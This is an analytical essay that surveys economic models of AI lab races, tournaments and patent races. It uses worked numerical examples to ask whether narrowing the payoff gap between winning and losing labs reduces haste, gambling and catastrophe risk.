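Holding π constant assumes that the gap between the winner and each other lab remains a quarter of the industry's total value. This fits a policy that redistributes a fixed total. With five labs, the winner gets 40% of that total and each of the others gets 15%. But if the prize stays the same and each new lab brings a business worth *B*, the total grows and π falls as labs enter. The hurdle then rises more slowly, reaching 8.25% with nine labs.

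In both calculations, Gan fixes the hazard of the whole industry at a given speed, so when a fourth lab enters, each lab's share falls from a third to a quarter. This isolates the effect of entry on incentives, but a company's system does not become safer because another company has started building one. As an alternative, Gan fixes the hazard that each lab creates.

| Number of labs | Hurdle with π held at 0.25 | Hurdle with fixed prize and own business for each entrant | The same, with fixed hazard per lab |
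|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 8.75% | 6.25% | 3.75% |

In the last column, each lab becomes slightly more cautious as others enter. Total danger may still rise, because at any given speed five labs create two thirds more hazard than three. It does rise in the cases Gan calculates, which have a larger prize and up to five labs.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches a more favourable result by assuming that the danger depends only on the most reckless player. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but if any player loosens them beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. An additional player that is no more reckless than the others therefore does not itself add danger. A small advantage also becomes less likely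 to win the contest because there are more rivals to beat.

In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as the catastrophe would cost. The formula for the safest equilibrium gives the following chances of catastrophe:

| Number of players | Less decisive contest (exponent 3) | More decisive contest (exponent 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
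| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Halving the prize in the more decisive two-player contest would lower the chance from 42% to 27%, so a smaller gap and additional entrants both help. However, in this model all players end up equally reckless, and the one that values winning most determines how reckless they can be. A sharing scheme that left out this player would have no effect, and a single entrant that valued winning more than the rest could make everyone less careful. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

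In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, new entrants increase the danger because when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and less into safety. This result is most relevant to policies that divide the existing supply of chips among more developers.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they can do both safety and capability work. This is nearly the opposite of encouraging new firms to enter.

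### Who would enter

More labs might want a share of the gains than could profitably compete for it. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which even losing teams pay for their research. A team's strength is *a*/*c* − *b*, where *a* is its highest possible chance of success, *c* the cost of a unit of research and *b* the difficulty of the problem. In the main version, teams try to maximise their chance of winning without losing money on average. The strongest team then invests so much that no weaker team can break even, so only the strongest competes.

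Suppose that the strongest team has *a* = 0.4, *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. It invests 0.5 and has a 25% chance of building AGI. If there is also a prize, worth half as much as the one for AGI, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, and the team could build that system with a probability of up to 40%, it raises its investment to 0.9. Its chance of building AGI then rises to 30%, even though the second prize was meant to calm the race.

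The second prize can also bring in a weaker team if the strongest one cares about profit. Without the second prize, a profit-maximising leader invests 0.19. A rival with *a* = 0.2 and the same costs and difficulty has a strength of 0.1 and stays out. With the second prize available to both, the leader would invest 0.3 on its own, but the rival's strength rises to 0.5 and it enters.

Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless recommend second prizes, which governments could offer by buying advanced but less dominant systems. They expect the extra investment to improve the quality of research and to raise the amount a team must spend to compete. But their equations contain no measure of safety, so higher quality in their model means only a better chance of success. They acknowledge that a second prize makes public control of AGI more urgent. Their prize resembles a payment for finishing second but differs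 from one because it rewards a partial technical success, which several teams could achieve.

### How rivals respond to one careful lab

A flatter curve might also help if it made labs more willing to slow down when a rival does. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's main case, however, if one lab adopts the very low common research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A voluntary safety agreement that lets each lab choose its own speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not lower the hurdle.

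Flattening could worsen how rivals respond when one lab slows down. If one of three evenly matched labs slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe but also more to gain from a little extra speed. The first effect is larger if the prize exceeds three times the value of each lab's business, and the second is larger if the prize is below that. The main case lies exactly on this boundary, with Π = 3*B*. Halving π reduces the prize to *B*, so rivals would speed up if one lab slowed slightly, although all the labs would still be slower than before the flattening.

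### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop rather than how fast to go. A firm that stops cannot start again, but it continues to earn profits from the technology it has. The danger comes from the more advanced firm's progress and ends once both firms have stopped. At first, each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

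In one example, the value of a firm's technology grows at a rate β as it advances, and the firm earns a share of this value that depends on its lead. γ measures how sensitive this share is to the lead. Each firm gets half if γ = 0, while a firm one unit ahead gets 73% if γ = 1 and 88% if γ = 2. The rate of disaster starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, which no longer depends on decisiveness.

For two level firms, a small advance by one raises its profits at a rate of β + γ/2. The second term is the gain in share. The advance is worthwhile as long as this rate exceeds the rate of disaster, λ₀*e*^(κ*t*). Setting the two equal gives an upper limit on how far the firms go:

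(1/κ)·log((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

Neither firm goes further, because each knows that if it stopped at the limit, the other would see this and stop too. With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Sensitivity of shares (γ) | Share of a firm one unit ahead | Upper limit | Chance of disaster by that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 4.68 | 94% |

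Reducing γ from 2 to 1 lowers the limit by about a quarter, while reducing γ from 1 to 0 lowers the limit by 71%. As in Tan's model, a modest change in the split has little effect, and the large reduction comes as the split nears equality. However, the firms may stop before they reach the limit, especially when γ is above about 1.8, where one firm may do best by stopping well before the other.

Even equal shares leave a 22% chance of disaster in this example, because the reward β for better technology remains. The two firms would also stop at the limit of 1.01 if they decided together, since equal progress by both does not change their shares. Equal sharing therefore removes the effect of rivalry but not the firms' interest in a more valuable product. People who bear the danger without receiving the profits might want both firms to stop much earlier.

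### When firms cannot see each other stop

The upper limit no longer holds if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first then falls behind while the danger continues. In a second example, with a constant rate of disaster λ, racing forever can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + δ)/(*r*·α),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, δ is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is again the discount rate. With λ = 1, α = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, the longest tolerable delay is 15 units of time.

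A policy that makes market shares less sensitive to a lead lowers α and δ together, because one firm's gain in share is the other's loss. If both fall by 0.15, the tolerable delay rises to about 21. If a policy only protects the follower, lowering δ by 0.15 and leaving α unchanged, the tolerable delay falls to 12. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found the same effect. These results favour taking some of the winner's gains over only adding a guarantee for the loser.

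In that model, Fudenberg and Koh also find that it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race once the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed at which safety improves. Lowering α and δ by the same amount reduces this threshold, so firms have reason to abandon the race at a lower level of danger. The same change does not affect the lower threshold given earlier, (1 − *g*)(α − δ).

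If safety improves at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that hides its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the rival's delay.

Faster detection can backfire when firms distrust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. With an average detection delay of 3 units, the two could still agree to stop at the same moment. If the delay falls to 1 unit, each would rather keep going until it confirmed that the other had stopped, so both race forever. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.6, because a firm is then willing to stop first.

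### Decisiveness and the capability gap

*Information Hazards in AI Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) models competitors that divide resources between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Competitors may also sacrifice safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close, whereas learning that they are far apart may lead them to compete less hard.

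The table uses Gan's contest formula to show how much the gap matters. It gives the increase in a lab's chance of winning if it arrives one month earlier, for two labs and two levels of decisiveness.

| Lead of one lab over the other | Less decisive contest (κ = 0.075) | More decisive contest (κ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 12 months | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 24 months | 0.9 points | 0.02 points |

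The more decisive contest gives each lab four times as much to gain from haste when the labs are level, but less when they are a year or more apart, because the result is then almost settled.

In the more decisive contest, helping the second lab close a 12-month gap makes an extra month of speed almost ten times as valuable to each lab. The difference between the first and second prizes would have to shrink by about 90% to cancel this out. In the less decisive contest, a reduction of about 18% would be enough.

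## Tournament theory: prize spread and the choice of gambles

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, although their skills have not changed. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain the raise as a prize that makes everyone at lower levels work harder. In their *rank-order tournament*, pay depends on rank, not on the margin of victory. Later economists let contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work.

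### How the gap between prizes affects effort

In Lazear and Rosen's model, two workers each produce μ + ε, where μ is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. The worker with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂. Let *g*(0) measure how likely the two workers' luck is to be almost equal, so that a little extra effort decides the contest. If effort costs *C*(μ), each worker increases it until

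(*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*g*(0) = *C*′(μ).

This is the same rule as in the worked example of the two labs, with *g*(0) as the contest's decisiveness. Suppose that luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and that effort costs μ²/2. Each worker then exerts effort of 2.8 when the prizes are 100 and 0, but only 0.56 when they are 60 and 40.

Adding 20 to both prizes would leave effort unchanged, because the gap between them stays the same. The level of the prizes affects only whether people enter the contest. Lazear and Rosen left the choice of variance for later work.

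### Gambling as a way to save effort

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) models contestants who choose both the average and the spread of their output. They take too much risk and make little effort. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) explain that more luck makes differences in effort matter less, so both contestants can work less hard without either becoming less likely to win.

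Suppose each worker can choose a method with a standard deviation of 10 or one with a standard deviation of 20, and both see each other's choice before deciding how hard to work. The prizes are 100 and 0.

| Methods chosen | Effort of each worker | Expected payoff of each, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2.8 | 46.0 |
| One safe, one risky | 1.8 | 48.4 |
| Both risky | 1.4 | 49.0 |

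Each worker gains by choosing the risky method, whichever method the other uses. With prizes of 60 and 40 instead of 100 and 0, the gain is only one twenty-fifth as large, because the effort cost that workers save is proportional to the square of the gap between the prizes. If the risky method cost an extra 0.5 to adopt, both workers would still choose it under the 100/0 split, but neither would under the 60/40 split.

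These figures depend on the shape of the distribution of luck as well as its variance. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that higher variance does not always reduce effort. In the two-worker formula, for instance, a new method reduces effort only if it makes a near tie less likely.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain low risk and high effort. Raising the second prize is different, because in a two-person contest that prize goes to whoever did worse, however badly they did.

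Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, keeps the top prize and adds a penalty for coming last, which lets the organiser control effort and risk separately. With three evenly matched contestants whose luck is as likely to help as to hurt, extra effort makes first place more likely and third place less likely, so the reward for effort depends on the gap between the first and third prizes. Taking more risk makes both first and third place more likely and second place less likely. Contestants therefore gain from gambling only if the gap between the first and second prizes is larger than the gap between the second and third.

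When three contestants compete for prizes of 100, 0 and 0, they have a reason to gamble. Prizes of 50, 0 and −50 remove it by making the gap between first and second equal to the gap between second and third, while leaving the gap between first and third at 100. Prizes of 100, 50 and 0 have the same gaps, so a second prize half as large as the first works as well as a penalty for coming last. In a race between two labs, the organiser cannot set the second prize separately from the last-place prize, because the runner-up is also last.

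### Three contestants who can choose any gamble

Many gambles are lopsided, such as a research project that will probably fail but might produce a breakthrough. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) therefore let contestants choose any distribution of performance with a given average and no values below zero. They also tested their predictions in the laboratory.

Consider their model with three contestants and an average performance of 1. First place pays *w*₁, second place pays *w*₂ and third place pays nothing, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. In equilibrium all three choose the same distribution. Let *u* be the probability that a given performance beats one particular rival. It beats both rivals with probability *u*² and exactly one with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*), so its expected prize is

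*w*₁·*u*² + 2*w*₂·*u*(1 − *u*) = 2*w*₂·*u* + (1 − 3*w*₂)·*u*².

This expected prize must rise in a straight line with performance. If the line curved upwards anywhere, a contestant could gain by replacing a middling result with a gamble between a better and a worse one. If it curved downwards, a contestant could gain by replacing such a gamble with its average. The line starts at zero, because a performance of zero comes last. Each contestant expects a third of the prize money and has an average performance of 1, so the slope of the line is one third. Performance is therefore three times the expected prize:

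*x*(*u*) = 3[2*w*₂·*u* + (1 − 3*w*₂)·*u*²].

Here *u* is also the quantile of the distribution. At *u* = 0.5, for example, the formula gives the median performance. The variance is the average of *x*² over all values of *u* from 0 to 1, minus the square of the mean:

9[4*w*₂²/3 + *w*₂(1 − 3*w*₂) + (1 − 3*w*₂)²/5] − 1 = 0.8 − 1.8*w*₂ + 1.2*w*₂².

| Split of prizes | Variance | Highest possible performance | Chance of performance below 0.5 | Average of the best of three |
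|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 41% | 1.80 |
| 80/20/0 | 0.49 | 2.4 | 32% | 1.62 |
| 67/33/0 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 50/50/0 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 18% | 1.35 |

A modest second prize achieves much of the reduction in variance. Raising it from 0 to 20% of the total lowers the variance by 0.31, while raising it from 20% to 40% lowers it by only another 0.22. In Tan's model of when to release an AI system, by contrast, a 20% runner-up share delayed release only slightly.

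When the top two places pay the same, the prize drops only between second and third place. Contestants then want to avoid coming last and gain nothing from an outstanding result. The distribution of performances becomes a mirror image of the winner-take-all one at half the scale, with most performances slightly above average and a tail of rare bad results. Even so, the chance of a performance below 0.1 is only 3% with this 50/50/0 split, compared with 5% with a 67/33/0 split and 18% under winner-take-all.

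The benefit depends on third place remaining worse than second. Fang and colleagues show that only how much each prize exceeds the lowest one matters. With a 60/40/0 split, the variance is 0.27. If outside money gives the third contestant 40 as well, the variance returns to 0.8, because first place is again the only prize above the lowest. Guaranteeing every losing lab the same minimum would therefore not reduce gambling in this model. It might still reduce haste, as it did in the earlier two-lab example.

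New entrants also increase gambling. If a fourth contestant joins and only the top two win prizes, the variance under a 60/40 split rises from 0.27 to 0.59. A fifth contestant raises it to 0.92, which is more than in the original winner-take-all contest among three.

### Whether flattening also reduces effort

In the three-contestant example, each extra unit of performance is worth one third of the prize money, however it is split. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) use a similar result to study effort in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. Their contestants choose their effort level and can then add any gamble that keeps their average performance the same and never takes performance below zero.

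Flattening the prizes reduces gambling without reducing effort. If each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, *n* contestants competing for a total prize of 1 each choose the effort *x* at which *x*·*c*′(*x*) = 1/*n*, where *c* is the cost of effort, regardless of how the prize is split. For three contestants and a cost of *x*², effort is about 0.41 with either a 100/0/0 or a 50/50/0 split.

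If each additional unit of effort costs less than the last, winner-take-all produces more effort than any other split. The same is true in the cases Kim and colleagues study where each additional unit at first costs more than the last and later costs less, or the reverse. In their model, an organiser who wants to maximise effort therefore has no reason to share the prize, although one who dislikes unpredictable output might. This is compatible with Hvide's finding that free gambling lowers effort, because Hvide compares contests with and without gambling, while Kim and colleagues compare prize splits when gambling is already possible.

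The result is less certain if taking or avoiding risks has its own cost. When each unit of effort costs more than the last, Kim and colleagues expect winner-take-all to be the worst prize split for encouraging effort if taking risks has a small extra cost, and the best if avoiding them does. Either could apply to an AI lab, which might have to pay for experiments with a new training method or for the testing that makes an existing one reliable. *Distributional Competition* (2026) instead attaches a cost to the choice of the whole distribution of outcomes, and doesn't require contestants to keep the same average.

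*Optimality of winner-take-all contests* finds that spreading the money over several competitions produces more effort than a single large prize if contestants are risk-averse and prudent, meaning they prepare more carefully when the future is uncertain. If AI labs are like this, a flatter prize curve could make them work faster.

### Leaders and laggards

A trailing contestant has reason to take a high risk to catch up, while the leader has reason to take a low risk to protect the lead. Jacober and Santos-Pinto trace this idea to a 1986 model by Bronars.

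Suppose three labs have scores of 4, 2 and 0 before the last stage of a race. One lab can choose between two methods, which add luck with a standard deviation of 1 or 3 to its score, while its rivals' scores stay fixed. The table shows how much that lab's expected payoff changes if it chooses the riskier method.

| Split of prizes | Leading lab | Second lab | Third lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | −23.0 | +23.0 | +9.1 |
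| 67/33/0 | −10.7 | 0 | +10.7 |
| 60/40/0 | −8.2 | −4.6 | +11.0 |
| 50/50/0 | −4.6 | −11.5 | +11.5 |

The second lab gambles if the gap between first and second prize is larger than the gap between second and third, and plays safe if it is smaller, so flattening the prize curve changes its decision. The third lab has more reason to gamble when second place is worth more, as in the earlier example of an untested method, but the difference here is small.

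These figures assume that the riskier method is no better or worse on average than the safer one. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-take-all contest in which only the trailing contestant takes a risky move if its average return is low. If the return is high, both contestants take it because it is a good investment. When the organiser can choose the prizes, winner-take-all is best only if the budget is small.

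Gambling also makes rank a poorer guide to ability. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) shows that rewarding people in lower ranks can help an organisation select on merit, even if some of them would not otherwise deserve promotion. In Kim and colleagues' summary of the argument, a less competitive policy gives candidates less reason to take risks, so their results reflect their ability more accurately.

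### Milder prizes and faster solutions

Gambling can delay the result the organiser wants. Suzuki (2010), in *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, models two contestants who choose between a safe method that takes a known time and a risky one that might take much less or much more. Each knows its own speed with the safe method but not its rival's. Suzuki's example is the Human Genome Project, in which the US National Institutes of Health used an established method and the company Celera used a new one.

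Suppose that two labs can each choose a safe method or a risky one. The safe method is equally likely to take two years or four. The risky method has a 30% chance of taking one year and otherwise takes 20. Each year of delay reduces the value of a prize by 10%, and labs that finish together share the prizes equally.

With prizes of 100 and 0, a four-year lab expects 26 from the risky method and 23 from the safe one, because the safe method can never beat a two-year rival. Four-year labs therefore choose the risky method. If both labs are four-year labs, there is a 49% chance that neither will have a solution for 20 years. Across all pairings of labs, the average time to the first solution is 3.9 years.

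With prizes of 60 and 40, the four-year lab expects 30 from the safe method and 20 from the risky one. Both labs therefore choose the safe method, and the first solution arrives after 2.5 years on average. The second prize has this effect because the loser receives it only after solving the problem. An unconditional payment would give the losing lab no reason to choose a method that finishes reliably.

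Suzuki proves that a suitable second prize exists for problems on which the risky method is usually slow. The organiser could instead hold a winner-take-all contest with some probability and otherwise pay each contestant half the money when it finishes. On easier problems, where the risky method is likely to be quick, winner-take-all already leads contestants to make the best choice. An organiser who wants only to minimise the longest possible wait might do better to hire one contestant than to hold a winner-take-all contest between two.

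Sharing the prize can also tempt contestants to work on something else. Suzuki addresses this with a deadline after which nobody receives anything. This works if the other work pays little and a distracted contestant is unlikely to finish in time. For AI, a deadline would bring back pressure to hurry. Reaching a solution faster also has a drawback, since a policy that discouraged gambling might bring a dangerous system sooner.

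### Overconfident contestants

The leaders of AI labs may overestimate their chances of winning. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model, two equally able contestants each believe they are ahead. A contestant who expects to win wants luck to matter less, which favours the safe method. But the safe method also makes effort matter more, so both contestants must work harder. When the imagined lead is large, the first effect outweighs the second and both play safe, but when it is small they still gamble.

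The earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 20 shows the pattern. With prizes of 100 and 0:

| Lead that each contestant imagines | Method | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | Risky | 1.4 |
| 1 | Risky | 1.4 |
| 10 | Safe | 2.2 |
| 20 | Safe | 1.0 |

Moderately overconfident contestants gamble less and work harder than realistic ones. Very overconfident contestants also play safe, but they put in less effort because they think they have almost won. With prizes of 60 and 40, an imagined lead of 1 is enough to make both contestants choose the safe method. Narrowing the prize gap reduces both the value of their imagined lead and the effort they would save by gambling, but it reduces the saved effort more.

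Overconfidence could therefore both reduce gambling and increase haste. Jacober and Santos-Pinto treat the extra effort as a gain for the organiser, who gets more output for the same prizes. If the effort goes into making AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it, the public might prefer less confident contestants.

### Risky performance and danger to others

In tournament models, a bad result harms the contestant who gets it and perhaps the organiser. An AI lab, however, can create a shared hazard without making its own performance less predictable. If it enlarges a familiar kind of model and skips the safety tests, it may know quite accurately how capable the model will be but very little about whether it will be safe. A lab that tries an unproven design that is likely to fail harmlessly takes a larger gamble on its performance, but may be less dangerous.

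The effect of flattening also depends on the performance level at which systems become dangerous. Suppose, in the three-contestant example, that any system that performs above a certain level is dangerous. The table gives the chance that at least one lab builds such a system.

| Split of prizes | Danger begins at 1.2 | Danger begins at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 75% | 65% |
| 67/33/0 | 78% | 58% |
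| 50/50/0 | 83% | 0% |

A flatter prize curve makes extreme results rarer and moderately good ones more common. This removes the danger if only exceptional systems are dangerous, but increases it if systems slightly better than average are dangerous too.

Most tournament theorists look for prizes that make people work harder, but slower work on AI capabilities could give safety researchers more time. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a smaller gap between prizes would slow this work. In the model by Kim and colleagues, it would do so only for some kinds of costs. Lower effort would be less welcome if labs also did less safety work. That might happen if customers chose the most reliable system and safety work helped a lab to win.

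## Patent races: rewards for the second inventor

Models of patent races describe haste more directly than models of tournaments, because inventors race to finish first, while tournament contestants usually compete on the quality of their results. They also address a practical problem, which is that many inventions are made separately by more than one person. Shapiro's *Prior User Rights* gives famous examples: Edison and Swan each invented a light bulb, Bell and Gray each invented a telephone, and Kilby and Noyce each invented an integrated circuit. An exclusive patent gives one inventor the whole market, and several economists and lawyers have proposed letting the other share it.

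Economists who study patent races ask whether society gets enough inventions at an acceptable cost. They leave out inventions that can do harm, and some of their conclusions reverse when speed is dangerous.

### What determines how fast firms race

In the standard model, a firm that spends more on research has a higher chance of making the discovery in any given month, but the date of discovery is random. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), firms pay for their research at the start. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), they keep paying until one of them succeeds. Jennifer Reinganum's later versions allow imitation, so the losers also earn something.

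Suppose that two firms race and pay as they go. Firm 1 makes discoveries at a rate of *h*₁ per year and firm 2 at a rate of *h*₂. Firm 1's research costs *c*(*h*₁) per year. As soon as one firm succeeds, it receives *W* and the other receives *L*. With a discount rate of *r*, firm 1 expects

(*h*₁·*W* + *h*₂·*L* − *c*(*h*₁))/(*r* + *h*₁ + *h*₂).

It increases its speed until any further increase would stop raising this amount, which happens when

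*c*′(*h*₁)·(*r* + *h*₁ + *h*₂) = *r·W* + *h*₂·(*W* − *L*) + *c*(*h*₁).

The left side is the cost of extra speed and the right side is its benefits. The term *h*₂·(*W* − *L*) is the gain from winning races the firm would otherwise have lost. The firm also collects its prize sooner (*r·W*) and stops paying for research sooner (*c*(*h*₁)). If *r* is small, the prizes affect spending almost entirely through the gap *W* − *L*. Entry depends on the whole expected payoff, because a firm joins the race only if it expects to recover the cost of setting up a laboratory.

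The table assumes a discount rate of 5% and a research cost of 100*h*² per year.

| Winner / loser | Gap | Discovery rate of each firm | Average time to first discovery | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 0.35 | 1.4 years | 30 |
| 60 / 40 | 20 | 0.12 | 4.2 years | 36 |
| 100 / 40 | 60 | 0.24 | 2.1 years | 53 |
| 120 / 20 | 100 | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 49 |

As in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, adding 20 to both prizes affects entry much more than speed. The 60/40 split also attracts entrants, even though it adds no money, because the firms spend less on competing to be first. If a lab cost 33 to set up, both firms would enter under the 60/40 split but not under winner-take-all. When each lab creates its own hazard, this extra entry could offset some of the benefit of a slower race.

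A large enough second prize also makes a firm slow down when its rival speeds up, whereas under winner-take-all it would speed up too. In the 60/40 race, each firm slows down because it expects 36 from racing but would receive 40 if its rival won today. For prizes that total 100, the response reverses once the loser's share exceeds about 36%.

These responses depend on when firms pay. If they pay for everything at the start, as in Loury's model, a faster rival discourages investment even under winner-take-all, because the firm is less likely to earn its money back. Lee and Wilde show that two of Loury's main conclusions depend on this assumption. AI labs pay in advance to build data centres and then continue to pay to run them.

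An established leader may also invest differently from its challengers. *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* cites Reinganum's 1985 finding that, with a fixed number of competitors, the leader invests less than each follower. One reason is that the leader's new product would replace one that already earns it money. If anyone can enter, the leader instead invests more than each follower. The paper argues that sharing the rewards may alter both predictions.

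### Whether races favour risky or similar projects

Firms also choose which projects to pursue. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare the projects that two competing firms choose with those that would be best for society. In their model, society uses only the better of the two results, and the firm that produced it receives that result's full value.

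If one firm has a result worth 90 and the other improves its own from 80 to 100, society gains 10 but the improving firm gains 100. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that firms invest too much in getting better or earlier results. Their equations imply that the distortion would disappear if the winner received only the difference between its result and the runner-up's. That prize would be very small in a close race, where a little extra speed is most likely to decide who wins.

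Races can also encourage gambling. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose the same project or one whose results range from 3 to 6. The wider range raises that firm's expected payoff by 0.28, but it raises the expected value of the better result by only 0.22, because some of the firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. If the project with the wider range cost 0.25 more, the firm would still choose it, even though society would lose.

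Narrowing the gap between the first and second prizes could overcorrect this. If the winner received 60% of the value of its result and the loser 40% of the value of its own, the firm's gain from the wider project would fall to 0.06. If the project cost an extra 0.10, the firm would then reject it, although society would benefit.

The bias towards risk depends on how common very good results are. Dasgupta and Maskin require the probability density to fall by less than 1% when the quality of the result rises by 1%. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, consider races with a symmetric distribution of invention times and find that firms' choices cannot be safer than is best for society, and may be riskier. In Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), the difference between private and social choices depends on how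 lopsided the distribution of results is.

Competing firms may also choose projects that are too alike. Suppose a conventional method has a 50% chance of success, and two firms using it succeed or fail together. If they split a prize of 100 when both succeed, each expects 25. One firm could switch to an unrelated method with a 30% chance of success, which would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 65%. But its expected payoff would fall to 22.5 while its rival's rose to 42.5, so it stays with the conventional method.

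With a 60/40 split, the firm would also earn 40 when only its rival succeeded. Its expected payoff from switching to the unrelated method would then be 30.5, so it would switch. This result depends on paying the loser even if its own project fails.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find that similarity between projects doesn't in itself matter to firms or society. Dasgupta and Maskin get a different result because, in their model, unusual projects have a disadvantage, such as a higher cost or a lower chance of success. *The road not taken* (2016) finds that tougher competition between finished products, which lowers profits, makes projects more varied.

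Variety is less attractive when a project can harm outsiders. If each of two projects has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 10% when they always fail together and 19% when they are independent. Society can use the better result and ignore the other, but one project's success does not undo a disaster caused by the other.

### Leaders and laggards

*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which leaders play safe and laggards gamble in a long race, as they do in a tournament. *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* (Cabral and Anderson) finds the same pattern when firms are patient and far enough apart. It also gives a condition under which both firms gamble when they are close, which soon makes one of them dominant. A close race may therefore encourage both AI labs to gamble, not just the one behind.

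The trailing firm may also choose a worse method. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), it does so to make its results less similar to the leader's. Suppose the leader's method has a 60% chance of success, and the leader loses its lead only if it fails while the other firm succeeds. A trailing firm that copies this method can never overtake, because both firms would succeed or fail together. A different method with only a 30% chance of success would put it ahead 12% of the time, so under winner-take-all it would choose the worse method.

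If the prizes were 60 and 40, and a firm had to succeed to receive either, copying the leader would be worth 24 to the trailing firm, while trying the different method would be worth only 14.4. Making the prizes more equal would therefore lead the trailing firm to return to the more promising method. For AI, this would be safer if the leader's method were also better understood.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start can drive a competitor out of the race if that competitor cannot leapfrog the leader. When research has several stages, a trailing firm may be able to move ahead at one of them, so the race can continue. Flattening the rewards would do little to reduce haste in a race that one firm has already won, but it could matter a great deal when leapfrogging is possible.

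### Runner-up patents

*Runner-up Patents* (Henry, 2010) proposes that later inventors share the patent if they make the discovery within a set time after the first inventor. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 and two competing sellers would earn 44 each, as in a market with a straight-line demand curve where firms choose how much to sell. If the second firm keeps working and its rate of discovery stays at 0.35 per year, it has about a 30% chance of qualifying within one year and a 50% chance within two.

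With a one-year window, the first inventor expects about 83 and the second about 13, before paying for further research, so the gap between them falls from 100 to 70. With a two-year window, they expect 72 and 22, and the gap falls to 50.

Henry finds that runner-up patents benefit society under very general conditions. An earlier version of *Runner-Up Patents* acknowledges that they may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the gains from competition between sellers outweigh this loss. The conclusion depends on lower prices being worth more to society than the lost research. Henry would use the length of the window, along with the duration and breadth of patents, to balance lower prices against the incentive to do research.

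If haste is dangerous, the weaker incentive is an advantage. But a runner-up patent also gives the losing firm a reason to finish after its rival succeeds, which an exclusive patent does not, and the firm may cut safety work to meet the one- or two-year deadline.

### The independent-invention defence

Patent law normally stops a second inventor from using an invention even if that inventor never saw the first one's work. In *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, Maurer and Scotchmer (1998) propose letting independent inventors sell their products freely. They expect that firms would rarely need to reinvent anything, because the patent holder would license the invention to them before they did.

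Suppose again that the monopoly is worth 100 and that reinventing the product costs 30. A competitor would enter, since it could earn 44. But if the patent holder licenses another firm at a low enough royalty, the market becomes too competitive for anyone else to recover the 30. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, the patent holder would need one licensee, its markup over production cost would fall from 10 to about 7.3, and its profit would fall to about 93.

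Because many firms want the licence, the patent holder can charge a fixed fee equal to the licensee's entire profit, leaving the licensee with no gain. A policy that only induces a leader to license its technology may therefore not make second place more valuable.

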